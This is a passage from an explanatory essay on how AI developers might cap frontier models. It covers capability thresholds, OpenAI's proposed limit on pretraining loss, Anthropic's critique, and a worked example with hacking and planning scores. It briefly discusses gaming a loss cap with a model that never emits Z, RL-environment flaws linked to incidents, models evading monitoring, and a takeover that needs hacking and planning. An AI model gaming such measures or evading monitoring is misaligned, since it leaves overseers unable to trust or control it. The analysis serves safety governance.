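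The companies have also loosened their rules for what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic used to promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, regardless of what competitors did. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused and others did not. It now publishes regular risk reports and separates its own commitments from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

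Thresholds of this kind suit uneven AI because a model can reach one while it is still bad at office work, as GPT-6 Astra did in hacking. But they cover only the abilities on the list. Anthropic's framework has no separate threshold for hacking, so the company's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking was a matter of judgment. Testing each ability separately can also miss a plan that combines several abilities, each below its own threshold.

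### One number for the whole model

OpenAI proposed a more general limit in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a huge body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants developers to track how well their models predict text. They would agree on limits and cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

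On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing their safeguards are adequate. They suggested Pachocki's measure as a yardstick. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), they also disclosed that in September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

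The measure is perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. The model reads up to some point and gives a probability, p, to every possible next fragment of a word. The tester looks up the probability it gave to the fragment that really came next, and repeats this through the whole text:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct fragment a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/4 the second. Its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so it is about as uncertain as somebody choosing between 2.83 equally likely options. Lower values of both are better. Developers measure this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from text before any reinforcement learning.

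OpenAI uses internal code that it keeps out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the losses that Pachocki disclosed. The other columns are calculated from these losses, assuming the usual natural logarithm.

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
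| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50% |

The differences look tiny, and the numbers don't explain why a model should start solving open problems at 0.76. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Whoever sets a safety limit based on loss therefore has to guess which abilities lie just beyond it. The loss also doesn't show where human-level ability falls, although Altman and Brockman describe their limits in terms of human ability.

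### What prediction has going for it

Loss has some advantages over a list of tests. A benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, but loss has kept falling. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. It also doesn't require anyone to choose a list of tasks. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it gives an early indication of what a model might become. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool for that reason.

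A model's loss may also be a better trigger for safety rules than computing power. California's 2025 AI safety law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below that number, including some that advanced the frontier. More efficient training can bring a model under a computing limit without making it less capable, but it would still lower the model's loss.

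OpenAI's figures also showed a change that outsiders could not have measured. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older pace and less than five months at the newer one.

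The philosopher Toby Ord questioned how real the jump is. He suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact, because OpenAI measures loss on code and recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that the choice of text made little difference to results for 19 models with published weights. This eases Ord's concern somewhat but does not settle it for OpenAI's own models.

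### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit on loss alone would stop the wrong models. OpenAI's models are the best example of this. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures below, with losses from OpenAI and capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

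| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same thing on Anthropic's scale. Their losses were nearly equal, but their scores were 130, 133 and 140. In both families the gains came after pretraining. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. (Anthropic's scores include many private benchmarks, so nobody should compare them directly with those that Epoch AI publishes.)

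GPT-4.5 is weaker evidence against the proposal than it seems if the aim is to limit what developers could build next. GPT-5.5 has a similar loss and is far more capable, so stopping at GPT-4.5's level in early 2025 would have constrained a good deal of later progress. The period before that counts more against the proposal. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted most of the shift to reasoning models.

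Ivanov's study suggests that a cap would roughly halve the pace of progress, with an uncertainty range from about a third to three quarters of the original speed. Among the 19 models, capability scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. At those rates, a gain of 20 points would take about 35 months under the cap and 18 months without it. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve, and isn't sure the result applies to leading closed models. Companies under a cap would presumably put much more effort into whatever it left unrestricted.

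Kaplan's main worry is that if a rule restricts pretraining, companies will rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, tasks in which a model practises for rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says the company has evidence that flaws in some of these environments contributed to recent incidents. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may also make abilities more uneven, and hacking is well suited to it.

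Companies could also cheat. Ivanov describes a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives the correct fragment a probability of zero whenever a Z comes up, so its perplexity is infinite, but it can be as capable as any other model. A real company would do something subtler, such as adjusting its training to worsen the measured loss without weakening the finished model, which Kaplan thinks would cost almost nothing.

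Comparing companies is difficult even if they are all honest. Suppose one model splits a text into 1,000 fragments and has an average loss of 0.8, while another splits the same text into 800 fragments and has an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 800, so they predicted the text equally well, but a limit of 0.9 would stop only the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix that, and Ivanov's figures include such a correction, but it wouldn't help if companies tested their models on different private texts. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

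Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He connects these measures to Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. Lorica also wants more attention on how much of the development work AI does and on whether monitoring is improving.

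Measuring the finished model solves the problem with GPT-4.5 and o3, but a general score still doesn't show what the model is good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a 164, but on software engineering Fable leads by 167 to 164. A limit of 165 on the general score would block Astra but allow Fable, which is better at software engineering, the skill most closely connected with hacking.

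### Watching the floor and the spikes

Morris and colleagues propose tracking an AI's capability floor together with its spikes. The companies already use their frameworks to check for spikes in areas such as weapons and hacking. Under the proposal, they would also treat a rising floor as a warning that more spikes may follow.

They reason that specialised skills grow out of ordinary ones. A model that cannot keep track of what it has tried will gain little from extra training in hacking, because it will repeat failed attacks. Once its memory and planning are adequate, the same training might sharply improve its hacking. A higher floor would also supply the other skills that a complicated plan requires. They also suggest tracking how quickly each ability is growing, so that people responsible for power grids or banks have time to prepare.

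Morris and colleagues leave this hypothesis for later research to test. Researchers could measure the floors of past models and see whether a higher floor predicted larger spikes in the next generation. They would have to correct for release dates, since newer models tend to have both higher floors and higher peaks.

The evidence so far is mixed. Hacking reached OpenAI's Critical level while agents still failed at much ordinary work, so one ability can spike while the floor is still low. The floor also depends heavily on which abilities are listed. GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025 both scored zero for storing new memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so the floor stayed at zero while the total score more than doubled. A floor that covers only the abilities a dangerous plan needs would probably be more useful, but choosing them means agreeing on what such plans require.

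### One model, three triggers

Suppose a developer has an older model and a new one. For each ability, a score of 100 matches the median expert. The developer has set thresholds for hacking, AI research and biology.

| Ability | Older model | New model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 130 | 160 | None |
| Hacking | 95 | 130 | 120 |
| Persuasion | 95 | 125 | None |
| AI research | 75 | 80 | 100 |
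| Biology | 65 | 70 | 90 |
| Planning against opponents | 20 | 35 | None |
| **Average** | **80** | **100** | |

The new model's six abilities average exactly expert level, but each one is above or below it. The model crosses the hacking threshold, so the developer restricts who can use it for hacking but doesn't have to do anything about persuasion.

The two models share the same pretraining, with a loss of 0.80, and the gains came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.78 would therefore stop neither. A limit of 100 on the average score would stop the new model, but partly because of its mathematics score. If that score had stayed at 130, the average would be 95 and the model would pass with the same hacking ability.

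Now suppose the developer flags any ability at least 25 points above the model's own average. In the older model, only mathematics qualifies. In the new one, mathematics, hacking and persuasion all do, and somebody has to decide that mathematics is harmless and persuasion needs testing. This rule, too, can miss a dangerous ability. If every ability in the older model had risen by 25 points, hacking would have reached 120 and crossed its threshold, but the rule would not have flagged it because it would still be only 15 points above the average.

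The floor, planning against opponents, has risen from 20 to 35. In this case the developer can't use that rise to anticipate the hacking spike, because both appear in the same release. But if a takeover would require both hacking and planning, weak planning is the remaining obstacle, and the developer has no threshold for planning.
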